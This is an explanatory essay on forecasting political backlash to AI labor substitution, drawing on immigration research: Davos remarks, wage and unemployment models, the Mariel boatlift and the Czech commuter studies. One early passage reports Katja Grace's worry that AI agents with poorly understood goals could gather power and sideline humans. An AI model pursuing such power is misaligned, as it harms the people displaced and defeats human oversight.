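# Predicting political backlash to AI labor substitution from research on immigration shocks

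## The comparison between AI and immigration

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of the work that people used to do, such as answering phones, translating documents and writing software. Nobody yet knows which workers and voters will organize against it, or where, and the direct evidence covers only a few years. Economists and political scientists have studied for decades how residents' earnings, opinions and votes change when many migrants arrive within a short time. Immigration looks similar to AI because both are new sources of labor that come from outside and often cost employers less. How much anyone can learn about AI from this research depends on how similar the two are, and the people who compare them mean quite different things by the comparison.

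The historian Yuval Noah Harari compared AI to immigration at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he told the audience that their countries would soon face an immigration crisis in which the immigrants would be millions of AIs, able to "travel at the speed of light without any need of visas". He said they would bring benefits, such as AI doctors, teachers and border guards, but would also take jobs, change the culture and have doubtful loyalties. These are the usual complaints about human migrants. Harari was not sure the complaints were true of all human migrants, but he was certain they would be true of the AIs. He said the AIs would be loyal to a corporation or government overseas, most likely in China or the United States, and that Washington urges other countries to shut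 their borders to people while opening them wide to American AI.

Jobs were a small part of Harari's talk, which led up to the question of whether countries should recognize AIs as legal persons that can own property, sue and run companies. The Christian Post still put jobs in its headline, *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026).

Katja Grace (2026), a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, compares AI to immigration point by point in *AI: Artificial Immigrants*. She calls advanced AI the embodiment of immigration "as envisioned in the conservative nightmare": locals admit newcomers for their cheap labor without clearly sharing their values. The newcomers undercut wages, then gather power until they sideline the original population, including the people who first profited from them. Grace takes no position on whether this picture is fair to human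 migrants. She argues that it fits the AI that is likely to come, and that AI would be worse in several ways, since foreigners, being human, at least have a lot in common with the locals.

In an earlier post, from April 2026, Grace separated two parts of this worry. One is a glut of cheap mental labor, which she thinks would be "actively great" by itself. The other is the arrival of many new agents, which she calls "guys", with goals of their own that nobody understands well. She thinks the danger comes from having both at once, with the new agents controlling most of the new labor. Research on immigration and wages is relevant to the glut of labor but much less relevant to the new agents.

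### AI in place of migrants

At the same Davos meeting, Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, made nearly the reverse point, that AI would remove the need for mass immigration. News reports differ on his reasoning. According to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir CEO Says AI to Make Large-Scale Immigration Obsolete* (2026), Karp expects AI to displace so many jobs that countries will no longer need migrants, while according to SiliconANGLE's *Palantir CEO says AI will eliminate the need for mass immigration* (2026), he expects there to be so many jobs on offer that migration becomes obsolete.

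Karp said "There will be more than enough jobs for the citizens of your nation", especially for those with vocational training. That fits the SiliconANGLE reading better, but plentiful jobs normally make employers want more migrants. His conclusion follows only if AI also pushes enough citizens out of office work to fill the vacancies. He seems to expect this, having predicted that AI will destroy humanities jobs (Fortune, 2026). He would still admit migrants with a very specialized skill.

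The idea predates Karp's talk. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2024), in *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?*, describe a proposal by the Parti Québécois, which campaigns for Quebec's independence, to meet labor shortages with automation and robots instead of immigrant workers. They had heard similar proposals in Japan and thought the Republican Party in the United States might adopt the idea. In September 2026 the American conservative writer Christopher Rufo argued that AI could be another answer to mass migration, as Bolt (2026) reported in *Here's How AI Could Help End Mass Migration*.

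These two uses of the comparison lead to opposite forecasts. If AI resembles a migrant, the voters who most dislike immigration are likely to join a movement against AI, but if AI does work that migrants would otherwise do, those voters have a reason to welcome it.

Pauline Hanson has campaigned against foreign workers in Australia for thirty years. Her party, One Nation, had reached 25 per cent in a national poll when The New Daily published the opinion piece *The invisible migrants reshaping Australian work* (2026), which asked where Hanson's policy on "AI immigrants" was. It then described Katherine, a 24-year-old receptionist at a Sydney clinic. Four days before Christmas, her managers called her and three colleagues into a meeting and told them that an AI would now take the phone calls.

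### Four links from arrival to backlash

A forecast based on immigration research depends on four steps, each causing the next: new labor arrives, pay and jobs change, people perceive a change, and they respond by voting and organizing. Any of these steps can fail to happen, and later sections test them one at a time.

Economists call a sudden rise in the labor available in a place or occupation a *labor-supply shock*. "Shock" means only that the change comes from outside and happens before firms and workers have had time to adjust, not that it does harm. For example, a border opens, and within a few months a city has 10% more people looking for work. AI's arrival, by contrast, can't be counted at a border. When a company releases a new model, the supply of translation rises wherever there is an internet connection, so the shock affects translators everywhere more than it affects any one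 city. It may also not affect workers at all, because a clinic may buy AI software and go on employing its receptionists for years.

Whether pay then falls or rises depends on whether the new labor is a substitute for existing labor or a complement to it. A *substitute* does the same work as you and lowers demand for yours, while a *complement* makes your work more valuable. The same translation program can be a substitute for a translator and a complement for a salesman who can now write to customers in Seoul. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), an advance in AI raises the value of what an extra worker produces if AI and labor are complements and lowers it if they are substitutes.

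Karp's forecast depends on which workers AI will complement and which it will substitute for. His example of a complement was the worker in an American battery factory who went to high school and does roughly what an engineer does in Japan. He said, in remarks also reported in Fox Business' *Palantir CEO suggests AI 'bolsters civil liberties'*, that with AI a company can retrain such people very quickly and their jobs will become more valuable. He thinks AI is a substitute for humanities graduates.

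Much of the research on AI and work relies on *AI exposure*, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or help with. Exposure does not measure job loss. If AI could do three of a job's ten equal tasks and help with another three, the job's exposure is 60 per cent, whether the employer dismisses the worker, pays her more because she now gets twice as much done, or never buys the software. A map of exposed jobs therefore shows where AI could affect workers, but not whether it will or whether they would gain or lose.

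AI's effect on people's pay is only loosely linked to how they perceive AI. Katherine knew what had happened to her job because her managers told her. A graduate who applies for forty jobs and hears nothing may never learn whether the cause was software, a weak economy or the other applicants, and may blame the wrong one. People also form views about AI well before it reaches their own workplace. Magistro and colleagues call people who expect AI to replace workers and lower wages "Substituters", and those who expect it to improve workers' skills and help the economy grow "Complementers". These are beliefs about AI in general, so a Substituter can have a job that AI is making more valuable. How AI is introduced may also matter. Luc Triangle, general secretary of the International Trade Union Confederation, said at Davos that workers who have little say in the introduction of AI see it "as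 a threat", according to Dawn's *'Jobs, jobs, jobs' the AI mantra in Davos* (2026).

*Backlash* means organized or electoral opposition to a change, through votes, ballot measures, strikes, protest or new laws. Worry about AI expressed in polls does not count, though it may come first. For worry to become backlash, a party, union or campaign has to take up the issue, and Hanson's case shows that a politician with an existing audience may not do so. Grace adds a difficulty that has no real counterpart in immigration. People use their own thinking to work out what their political interests are and to bargain for them, and this becomes harder when the other side can buy large amounts of thinking from AI.

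The whole chain is less likely to hold than any one of its links. If, for illustration, each link had a 70 per cent chance of holding once the previous one had held, the chance of all four holding would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. The chance of backlash could be higher, because backlash may well arise in other ways. Research on technology and politics usually describes the four links in order, with machines displacing workers or lowering their pay before a political fight begins, mostly over compensation and retraining. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of AI and work across 33 parliaments, finds this account too narrow for AI, where politics already extends beyond dealing with losses after they occur. Opposition based on what people expect could skip the first two links.

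### How researchers test a link

Comparing cities that have many migrants with cities that have few gives misleading estimates of how migrants affect wages, because migrants choose where to go. They move to cities where business is good and pay would have been high without them. Comparing votes across towns raises the same problem if migrants avoid hostile ones. So does comparing firms by AI adoption, since the firms that adopt it early may be the ones that were growing anyway.

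Researchers get around this with a *natural experiment*, an event that exposes only some places or people to a change, for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. For example, if a government assigns refugees to towns by lottery, researchers can compare later elections in towns that received refugees with those in towns that did not.

In practice, a lottery rarely decides which towns are affected, so the towns usually differ to begin with. *Difference-in-differences* deals with this by comparing changes instead of levels. Say an anti-immigration party goes from 10 to 16 per cent of the vote in towns where the state opens a refugee center, and from 9 to 12 per cent in similar towns without one. The party gained 6 points in the first group and 3 in the second, so the estimated effect of the center is 6 − 3 = 3 points. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same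 amount without the centers. Nobody can check this directly, so researchers usually look at whether the two groups moved together over several earlier elections. They also need towns that the change has not affected, which are easier to find for refugee centers than for AI software that every town can download on the same day.

Where no lottery or sudden event is available, many studies use a *shift-share design*. It predicts each place's exposure from its earlier make-up and a national trend, so as to separate cause from coincidence. Migrants tend to settle where people from their country already live. If 2 per cent of a country's Polish-born residents lived in a certain town in 1990, and 100,000 more Poles arrive in the country over the next decade, the design predicts 2,000 for that town, whether or not its factories are hiring. With several countries of origin, the researcher adds up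 the predictions:

$$\text{predicted arrivals}_r = \sum_k s_{rk} \, M_k$$

Here $s_{rk}$ is town $r$'s earlier share of all residents born in country $k$, and $M_k$ is the number of new arrivals from $k$ in the whole nation. The researcher then tests whether wages or votes changed more in towns with high predicted arrivals. The same calculation works for robots, with industries replacing birth countries and new robots per industry replacing arrivals. The method's weakness is that the earlier shares may reflect conditions that still affect the town. If the first Poles came to work in the town's coal mines, and the mines have been closing ever since, the closures may explain falling wages there better than Polish immigration does.

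A *survey experiment* randomly assigns respondents to read different information or scenarios and compares their answers. Half of a sample might read that a company is replacing a hundred clerks with software, and the other half that it is replacing them with workers abroad, before everyone answers the same question about whether the government should step in. Because the assignment is random, a large enough gap between the two halves must come from the wording. The experiment measures how people respond to a paragraph on a screen, which may differ from how they vote two years later.

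The designs also test different links in the chain from arrivals to votes. Studies of wages test whether new labor changes pay, and survey experiments mostly test perception. Studies that link arrivals directly to votes can show that refugees changed an election without showing why. The reason matters a great deal for AI, because an effect caused by falling wages may carry over to software that also lowers wages. There is much less reason to expect this if votes changed because voters disliked hearing a foreign language in the street.

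## What economic models say about new workers and new machines

If falling pay is part of what turns voters against new labor, predicting backlash requires predicting when new labor lowers pay. Most research on immigration and pay starts from a simple model that Dustmann and Schönberg (2025), in *Linking Empirical Evidence to Theory*, call canonical. In this model, firms use labor and capital (buildings, machines and tools) to make a single product, and immigration only adds labor.

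### More workers, the same machines

A firm goes on hiring as long as one more worker brings in more money than that worker costs. Each extra worker brings in a little less than the one before, because the same machines have to serve more people, so the firm stops when the last worker's output is worth exactly the wage. In the simplest version all workers are interchangeable, and everyone earns what the last one adds. The usual formula is

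$$Y = A\,K^{1/3}L^{2/3}, \qquad w = \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{Y}{L}$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ capital, $L$ labor, $A$ the state of technology and $w$ the wage. The exponents are also the shares of income: two thirds goes to workers and one third to the owners of capital.

Suppose a town with a self-contained economy has 100 workers who produce $9 million a year. They earn $60,000 each, $6 million in all, and the owners of the machines get the other $3 million. Ten migrants arrive without any capital and do the same work as everyone else. Output is multiplied by $1.1^{2/3}$, so it rises by 6.6% to $9.59 million. Output per worker falls by 3.1%, and so does the wage, to about $58,100. The owners still get a third of output, so their return rises by 6.6%.

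That higher return attracts investment. Once the owners have added 10% more machines, each worker has as much equipment as before, and the wage is back at $60,000. The return on capital is also back to its original level, and the town is 10% bigger. In this model, pay stays lower only until investment catches up, and it may hardly fall at all if firms expect the migrants. The National Academies' *The Economic and Fiscal Consequences of Immigration* (2017) cites a simulation in which the United States permanently stops all immigration and wages gradually rise to 0.8% above their earlier trend. Dustmann and Schönberg warn, though, that a model's long-run predictions can change a lot depending on how easily it assumes capital expands.

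### A small gain and a large transfer

Before the new machines arrive, the town's original workers have lost about $188,000 a year between them and the owners have gained about $197,000. Residents as a group are $9,000 better off, which economists call the *immigration surplus*. It exists because the first of the ten migrants adds slightly more output than the tenth, while employers pay all ten what the tenth adds. The owners keep the difference. As a share of output it is roughly

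$$\frac{1}{2}\, s_L \, e \, m^2$$

where $s_L$ is labor's share of income, $e$ is the percentage fall in wages for each 1% of extra labor, and $m$ is the number of newcomers relative to existing workers. For the town that is ½ × ⅔ × ⅓ × 0.01, or about 0.1%.

The surplus is proportional to the square of $m$, so it is tiny for small inflows. The National Academies calculated that in a $17.5 trillion American economy, 1% more workers would lower wages by 0.35% and leave natives $199 million better off, while moving $39.6 billion from wages to the owners of capital. The transfer is nearly 200 times the gain. With 10% more workers, it is still about 20 times the gain, as in the town.

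These effects matter because families draw different proportions of their income from wages. In the National Academies' figures, pay and pensions make up 91% of income for people in the top 10% but below the top 5%, and only 33% for the top 0.01%. The losses fall on people who live off their pay, and most of the gains go to a much smaller group. In the one-skill model, both the losses and the gains disappear once capital has caught up.

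### College workers and everyone else

Newcomers usually resemble some workers more than others. Suppose there are two groups, college-type workers ($C$) and other workers ($N$). How easily employers can swap one for the other is the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$, and relative pay follows

$$\frac{w_C}{w_N} = a\left(\frac{C}{N}\right)^{-1/\sigma}$$

with $a$ a constant that reflects how much employers need each group. If $\sigma$ is 2, a 20% rise in college-type labor multiplies the pay ratio by $1.2^{-1/2}$, or 0.913, so college pay falls about 9% relative to other pay. To see who gains in absolute terms, assume that college workers earn half of all wages and that capital again gets a third of income:

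| | Before capital grows | After capital has grown |
|---|---|---|
| College pay | −7.3% | −4.4% |
| Other pay | +1.6% | +4.8% |
| Return on capital | +6.4% | no change |

The relative loss of 9% is the same in both columns. Investment reduces college workers' absolute loss but doesn't eliminate it, unless people change what they study or the work they do. Everyone who works alongside graduates gains.

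In the right-hand column, the average pay of the original workers rises by 0.2%. Other numbers would also give a rise, though its size would differ. In *Monopsony and the Wage Effects of Migration*, Amior and Manning (2021) prove that once capital can expand freely, migrants whose mix of skills differs from that of natives must raise what the average native adds to output, however many kinds of worker there are. Whether natives' pay rises as a result depends on their employers. Amior and Manning argue that firms can underpay migrants more easily than natives but can't set wholly separate wages for the two groups, so a larger migrant share lets firms hold down everyone's pay. Their estimates from American census data suggest that this outweighs the gain for native workers, in which case the money goes to firms.

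### When jobs are scarce

Everyone who wants work in these models has it, so the models can't represent the most common complaint about migrants, that they take jobs. Michaillat (2026), in *Modeling Migration-Induced Unemployment*, builds a model that can. Jobseekers and vacancies take time to find each other, and a jobseeker's chance of finding work depends on *tightness*, the number of vacancies per jobseeker. Michaillat also assumes that each extra worker adds less output in the short run, and that wages don't fall far enough for firms to want every newcomer.

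When migrants arrive, more people compete for each vacancy. Recruiting becomes easier, so firms add jobs, but fewer than the number of migrants. Locals who lose a job therefore take longer to find another, though firms dismiss them no faster than before. If 3% of workers lose their jobs each month and 57% of jobseekers find one, unemployment settles at 3 ÷ (3 + 57), or 5%. If competition cuts the share of jobseekers who find work to 47%, unemployment settles at 6%.

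When the model is matched to the United States, 100 migrants put 33 locals out of work if there is one vacancy per jobseeker, 49 if there is half a vacancy, and 20 if there are two. The average across eleven actual episodes that Michaillat collected is 37. Firms gain because they fill posts more easily, and in a tight labor market their gain exceeds local workers' losses. The same number of migrants can therefore help a place in a boom and hurt it in a slump, so anyone forecasting backlash has reason to watch the business cycle as well as the number of newcomers. With two skill groups, unemployment always rises in the group the migrants join. It also rises in the other group if employers can easily substitute one for the other, and falls if they can't.

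### Migrants as customers

The economist Noah Smith argues on the blog Noahpinion that migrants add to demand for workers as well as supply, because it takes labor to provide the apartments they rent, the food they buy and the haircuts they get. He thinks the two effects mostly cancel out. He compares migrants to babies, since each generation adds workers but wages don't fall every time the population grows.

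The National Academies' account seems to contradict Smith's. In it, migrants' spending doesn't raise the demand for labor until capital adjusts, because that demand depends on what the economy can produce. The two accounts differ mainly on timing. In the long run, population growth doesn't change wages because investment keeps pace with it, and customers are one reason firms invest. In the short run, Smith's argument is stronger for barbers and landlords, who sell only to people nearby, than for a factory that exports its goods. Dustmann and Schönberg note that research on immigration has largely ignored migrants' consumption, so the size of its effect is less certain than Smith suggests.

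### Ten migrants or ten workers' worth of software

AI fits into this framework with hardly any change. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) adds the amount of AI that firms use to the number of workers it can replace, exactly where migrants would be added. If the town's firms buy software that does the work of ten people, output again rises to $9.59 million, the wage again falls to about $58,100, and the return on machines rises by 6.6%. AI differs from immigration in where the rest of the money goes, how much of the new labor there can be, and who spends the proceeds.

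The ten migrants earned about $581,000 in pay. If AI does their work instead, the same sum goes to the owners of the models and computers, who spend part of it on chips, electricity and engineers. If those owners live in the town, residents as a group gain far more than they would from immigration, but if the owners live abroad, residents gain only the $9,000 they would have gained from immigration. This is an economic counterpart to Harari's worry at Davos about AIs loyal to a foreign company. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), competition erodes the ordinary return to domestic firms, and the lasting surplus goes to foreign owners of intellectual property.

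The gains and losses also grow quickly as the software does more work. If it did the work of 100 people and the town had the same machines as before, the original workers would lose about $1.24 million and the owners of the machines would gain about $1.76 million. The surplus would rise to nearly 6% of the town's original income, and none of it would go to people who live on wages.

Labor's share of income can fall even while wages rise. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, AI lowers wages only if it can replace labor much more easily than existing estimates suggest. Labor's share falls at a much lower threshold, when the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor exceeds 1, because output then grows faster than wages.

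Suppose a translator earns $40 an hour, and a program can do an hour of the same work for $5 of computing. If employers could buy only a little of the program's work, just as only so many translators can immigrate in a year, translators' pay would fall by a few percent. But the program can do a million hours of work for about $5 each. Every employer who pays more than that has a reason to switch, so nobody can earn much more than $5 an hour for exactly that work.

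If an editor paid $40 an hour has to spend 15 minutes checking each hour's worth of the program's output, checking adds $10 to the program's $5 cost, and the ceiling on a translator's pay rises to $15. A translator who can earn $25 teaching will do that instead, so her pay falls only to $25. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models the extreme case in which AI can do all work and computing power grows without limit. A person's pay is then at most the price of the computing needed to copy the most demanding thing that person can do. Pay doesn't fall to zero, because computing has other uses and so always costs something.

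A ceiling of this kind affects pay differently than competition with migrants does. In the two-skill model, pay depends on the size of each group, so if some graduates retrain as electricians, the remaining graduates earn more. Jackson and Kanik find that the pay gap between workers AI replaces and workers who help build it depends only on how productive AI is, whatever the size of the two groups. Retraining therefore helps the workers who switch, with little effect on the pay of those who stay. By the same logic, keeping foreign translators out would not protect a translator whose pay AI already caps.

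Investment also no longer reliably restores wages. In the town, high returns attracted more machines, which pushed wages back up. High returns from AI can lead investors to buy more AI, which adds to the competition the same workers face.

The supply of computing is limited because chips and power stations have to be built. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), the same advance in AI raises consumption by 8.03% when the supply of computing responds strongly to its price and by 5.70% when it responds weakly. Market power also affects the outcome, but with immigration it belongs to employers, who can hold pay down, whereas with AI it would belong to a monopoly seller, who would charge more. In Jackson and Kanik's model, the higher price slows adoption, and the workers whom AI replaces lose less.

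The low price of AI that caps some people's wages also makes AI valuable to others. If the program cost $38 an hour, a translator paid $40 would lose her work and her employer would save only $2. At $5, the employer would save $35, which would go into lower prices or higher profits and could pay for something else. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) similarly argues that automation could be good for workers, but only if it vastly outperforms them.

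If the ten migrants spent two fifths of their pay on local services, that would be about $232,000 a year, enough to pay four people in the town's shops, cafés and clinics. Software doesn't buy those services, and the owners of the AI may spend the money in another state or put it into a data center a thousand miles away.

The consequences for a whole economy are more disputed. Turkovic (2026), in *Is AI Quietly Contracting the World Economy?*, quotes a model by the economists Falk and Tsoukalas in which, at the limit, "firms automate their way to boundless productivity and zero demand". That could happen only if the owners neither spent nor invested what the workers lost. Most models leave out this collapse in demand. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, state that their model can't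 produce a spiral in which lost jobs cut spending and so cost more jobs. A loss of customers is much more plausible in a single town whose AI suppliers are elsewhere.

### Which conclusions carry over to AI

In every version of the model, workers whom migrants or software can replace lose relative to workers whose labor complements the newcomers. Korinek and colleagues compare three scenarios for 2030, without saying how likely each is. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Pay in office, sales, professional and management jobs is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other jobs is 34% higher. In the modest scenario, the differences are small. The migrants voters worry about most tend to do manual work, so the workers likely to lose from AI are nearly the opposite group from those likely to lose from immigration.

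In these models, AI also shifts income from pay to profits, as immigration does, and the shift can be much larger. In the same extreme scenario, labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%.

Scarce jobs are a danger with AI as well. A migrant competes for a vacancy, whereas software may remove it, and either way a local jobseeker waits longer. Korinek and colleagues use Michaillat's idea of rationed jobs and get results ranging from 0.1 percentage points of extra unemployment in the modest scenario to almost one in five cognitive workers out of work in the extreme one. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, firms hire fewer hours for existing products after 15 years, a loss equal to 2.16% of the original total hours, while new products add 2.42%. Total hours end up slightly higher, but they dip at first and take about four years to recover, so voters would see the losses first.

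Theory is less settled on whether workers as a whole lose. Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot Arithmetic*, show that new technology raises average pay if it makes investment goods cheaper relative to consumer goods, as has happened. Restrepo reaches a similar result with a thought experiment. A group of workers could always fence off an area without AI and produce as they did before, so workers' total pay in the new economy must be at least as high as in the old one. The argument fails if something else is scarce, such as land or energy, because the fenced-off workers would have to outbid the AI economy for it. Pay fell in the town because its machines were scarce in this way. Chandar, in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, describes a *Wall Street Journal* panel of economists who all expected AI to raise productivity. Five expected it to reduce employment on balance, eight expected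 no change and two expected a gain.

Of the immigration model's predictions, the one that losses fade applies least well to AI. Investment may add more AI, as described above, and moving to other work is harder. The National Academies describes how American workers can shift toward jobs that depend on talking and writing when migrants who speak little English arrive, but language is one of the things AI does best. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, finds that automation and AI each tend to affect jobs that need similar skills, so the jobs a displaced worker could most easily move to are often under pressure too. He estimates that workers recover only about 20% of their lost pay by changing occupation.

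## What happened to pay and jobs when migrants arrived

In the model town of 100 workers, ten migrants lowered everyone's pay by about 3% until the owners bought more machines. Something similar has happened in a few real places, where a political decision sent a large number of workers to one area within months. Economists have studied these episodes and still disagree about the most famous one.

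### Miami, 1980

On April 20, 1980, Fidel Castro announced that Cubans who wanted to move to the United States could leave from the port of Mariel. More than 100,000 had reached Florida by June 3, and about 125,000 by October. Most of the people who came in this Mariel boatlift settled in Miami, where the labor force grew by about 7% in a few months. Castro's decision had nothing to do with Miami's economy, so the boatlift is close to an ideal natural experiment.

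Card (1990), in *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market*, compared Miami with Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Tampa-St. Petersburg. He found virtually no effect on the pay or unemployment of less-skilled workers, even among Cubans who had come earlier. The simplest models predict a fall in pay, at least at first, so economists looked for an explanation. According to *How Did the Miami Labor Market Absorb the Mariel Immigrants?* (2004), people in Miami used computers at work less after the boatlift than people in cities that had started from a similar level, even within the same industry and occupation. Miami's firms seem to have chosen methods that need more unskilled labor, which would have helped unskilled locals as well as the new arrivals. Software may not help workers in this way, because an office that reorganizes around a cheap program may adopt methods that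 suit the program and leave no work for its clerks.

In *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos*, Borjas (2017) argued that Card had looked at too broad a group. About 60% of the Cubans had not finished high school, compared with 27% of Miami's existing labor force. By Borjas's count, the boatlift added 18% to the number of workers without a high-school diploma and only 3% to the number of college graduates. He therefore looked at non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 59 without a diploma, and found that their weekly pay fell by 22% between 1979 and 1985 relative to the same group in Card's four comparison cities. Borjas also objected that Card had picked those cities partly for their employment growth up to 1984, four years after the boatlift. Relative to four cities where employment had grown at Miami's pace before 1980, pay fell by 35%. It had recovered by 1990, and men with more schooling saw no substantial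 drop.

The government survey behind these figures reached only 15 to 27 such men a year in Miami during the 1980s, so Borjas averaged three years at a time to reduce the noise. As a rough calculation, if weekly pay in the group typically varies by about 50% around its average, the change between two single years with 18 men each has a margin of error of about 33%. Pooling three years on each side reduces it to about 19%. If the survey reached the same kinds of men before and after the boatlift, a fall of 35% is hard to attribute to chance, while one of 22% is close to the margin of error.

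Clemens and Hunt (2019), in *The Labor Market Effects of Refugee Waves*, argue that the Mariel boatlift didn't cause the measured fall in pay among Miami men without a high-school education. The share of black men in the small survey samples used to measure their pay rose at about the same time, for reasons unrelated to the boatlift, and black men earned less on average. Suppose black men earn $200 a week and other men $300, and the sample goes from half black to three-quarters black. Average pay falls from $250 to $225, or 10%, although nobody's pay has changed. Clemens and Hunt conclude that the evidence from refugee waves doesn't support claims of large losses for workers without a high-school education.

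Giovanni Peri and Vasil Yasenov also reexamined workers without a diploma and found that Card's result held up. They used a larger sample that included women, non-Cuban Hispanics, and teenagers aged 16 and over. Borjas objected that many of those Hispanics had immigrated after 1980 and that most of the teenagers were still at school. Researchers therefore had to choose between a small sample of men who closely matched the people at risk and a larger sample that matched them poorly.

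In his reply to Clemens and Hunt, Borjas suggested looking at other measures of Miami's labor market because his results were sensitive to the choice of sample. He and three colleagues had already begun doing this in 2018. Michaillat reports that they found vacancies per jobseeker in Miami fell by 40% relative to comparable cities. Vacancies are a better guide here than pay data from a sample of 18 men, and they suggest that work became harder to find.

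Card's finding on pay has held up fairly well for less-skilled workers as a group. For men without a diploma, the survey is consistent with anything from no effect to a fall in pay of about a third that lasted less than ten years.

### Czech commuters in Bavaria

Germany provided a cleaner case with much better records. From January 1991, fourteen months after the Berlin Wall fell, Czechs could take jobs in German districts along the border but had to go home every day. Landlords as well as tenants had to report to the registry office, so a commuter could not legally rent a home nearby.

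By June 1992, Czechs made up about 3% of employment in the border region and about 10% in the towns closest to the border. Towns more than 50 kilometers away had hardly any Czech workers. *Labor Supply Shocks, Native Wages, and the Adjustment of Local Employment* (Dustmann, Schönberg and Stuhler, 2017) used distance to the border to predict how many Czechs each town would get, and compared the border towns with similar towns further inland. Its annual social-security data covered almost all workers except civil servants and the self-employed. Until 1990, pay and employment had followed similar trends near the border and further away.

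This case resembles AI more closely than Miami does, because the Czech commuters spent most of their money at home, as distant owners of AI software may do. The Cubans in Miami were customers there as well as workers. Half of the commuters had no vocational training or degree, compared with 28% of the existing workforce, and a quarter of them worked in construction.

The table shows how much lower local pay and employment were by 1993 for every percentage point that Czechs added to a town's employment.

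| Local workers | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.13% | −0.93% |
| Without vocational training or a degree | −0.20% | −1.37% |
| With vocational training or a degree | −0.11% | −0.50% |
| Under 30 | −0.32% | −0.83% |
| 30 to 49 | −0.10% | −0.53% |
| 50 and over | −0.07% | −1.95% |

At these rates, in a town where Czechs came to 10% of employment, pay was about 1.3% lower and local people's employment about 9% lower than they would otherwise have been. For the same number of arrivals, the one-skill model predicts a 3% fall in pay and no job losses. Michaillat's model with scarce jobs comes closer to what happened. Pay was rising by about 3% a year after inflation, so most workers in these towns probably noticed a smaller raise rather than a pay cut.

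Locals over 50 lost the most work, even though fewer than 4% of the commuters were over 50. Dustmann and colleagues offer two explanations. Older workers could fall back on unemployment benefits and early pensions, while young ones accepted lower pay to get a career started. Employers could also hold down a young worker's pay by giving a smaller raise, which doesn't work for someone whose pay has already stopped rising. So who stops working can depend on who has other income as well as on who competes most directly with newcomers.

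Lower hiring accounted for almost nine-tenths of the fall in local employment. Hiring and pay both fell immediately, while departures rose only later and by much less than hiring fell.

Dustmann, Otten and colleagues (2026) later reanalyzed the policy in *The Effects of Immigration on Places and People*, separating what happened to the towns from what happened to the people in them. Their estimates imply that in a town with 10% Czech employment, locals who had a job before the policy were only 1.4 percentage points more likely to be out of work by 1993, and the difference had disappeared by 1995. For locals over 50, the increase was 11 points, and it lasted. Locals who were already out of work when the Czechs arrived were 4 points less likely to find a job by 1993, and those who did earned about 7% less than they would have otherwise.

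Average local pay hardly changed, even though the pay of people who kept their jobs fell. Suppose a firm pays two workers 100 marks a day and two workers 60, an average of 80. If everyone's pay drops by 5% and one of the low-paid workers leaves without being replaced by another local, the other three earn 95, 95 and 57. The average rises to 82, although all three earn less than before. In the border towns, the locals whom firms still hired were better paid than the usual recruit, which almost exactly hid the fall. In Miami, a change in who was in the sample may have had the opposite effect, making pay appear to fall when it hadn't.

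Immigration researchers often describe locals moving into better work when migrants arrive, as in the National Academies' example of Americans who shift to jobs that depend on talking and writing. Dustmann and colleagues followed individuals and found almost none of this among adults in the border towns. School leavers adjusted much more easily. For every percentage-point rise in the Czech share of employment, the number of local apprentices rose by about 1.3%, as young people trained for a trade when the unskilled jobs had gone.

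The scheme became less popular, and from 1993 the share of Czech workers fell, partly because the authorities applied the rules more strictly after complaints that conditions for locals had worsened. All four links from arrival to backlash appeared here on a small scale, over about three years. Firms had dismissed few people by then, so a forecaster who waits for mass layoffs may predict a backlash too late.

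The effects were probably larger than in most migrations because the inflow was sudden and the region had seen little earlier immigration. Dustmann and colleagues also point out that firms may have thought the inflow was temporary and so not invested in more equipment.

### Mathematicians and programmers

Most natural experiments involve manual workers, while AI competes mainly with desk workers. In a 2012 article, George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied the mathematicians who emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, many of them to the United States. American mathematicians whose research overlapped with Soviet specialties became less productive afterwards, and more of them moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The number of professorships doesn't grow quickly when more good mathematicians arrive, so jobs were scarce even at the top. The study also shows that workers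 can be close substitutes only within a narrow specialty. All of these people had doctorates in the same subject, but the losses depended on which branch they worked in.

Programmers and engineers often come to the United States on H-1B visas, which let firms hire skilled foreigners. When firms ask for more visas than the law allows, the government holds a lottery, so researchers can compare firms that won with firms that lost. Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen did this and, according to a summary by Dustmann and colleagues, found that the extra visas crowded out other workers in the firms that received them. The design can't show what happened to the workers whom the winning firms would otherwise have hired, who may have taken jobs at firms that lost. The Bavarian results also show that a firm can employ fewer locals while hardly any of its existing staff lose their jobs.

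### Averages across many episodes

Michaillat finds that, on average, 37 locals were pushed into unemployment for every 100 arrivals. The average covers eleven studies, including those of Miami and Bavaria, in which wars, the end of empires or economic crises moved people. The median is 31. The figures range from 15 in Miami to about 72 in Bavaria and in Italy, which received refugees from the Arab Spring in 2011, so the average is a poor prediction for any single place.

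Michaillat's average also combines quite different measures of job loss. In American cities during the Great Depression, hourly pay hardly changed when migrants came from other parts of the country, but every 100 arrivals caused 21 locals to lose places in relief work and another 19 to go from full-time to part-time work. The average counts the 21 but not the 19. His Bavarian figure counts everyone without a job, which would include people who retired early or started an apprenticeship. His Miami figure is based on the unemployment rate of Cubans, which was about 3 points above normal in 1980 and 1981. Card concluded that earlier Cuban immigrants had not suffered much, so some of that rise may have been newcomers still looking for work. If so, the true figure for locals would be lower than 15.

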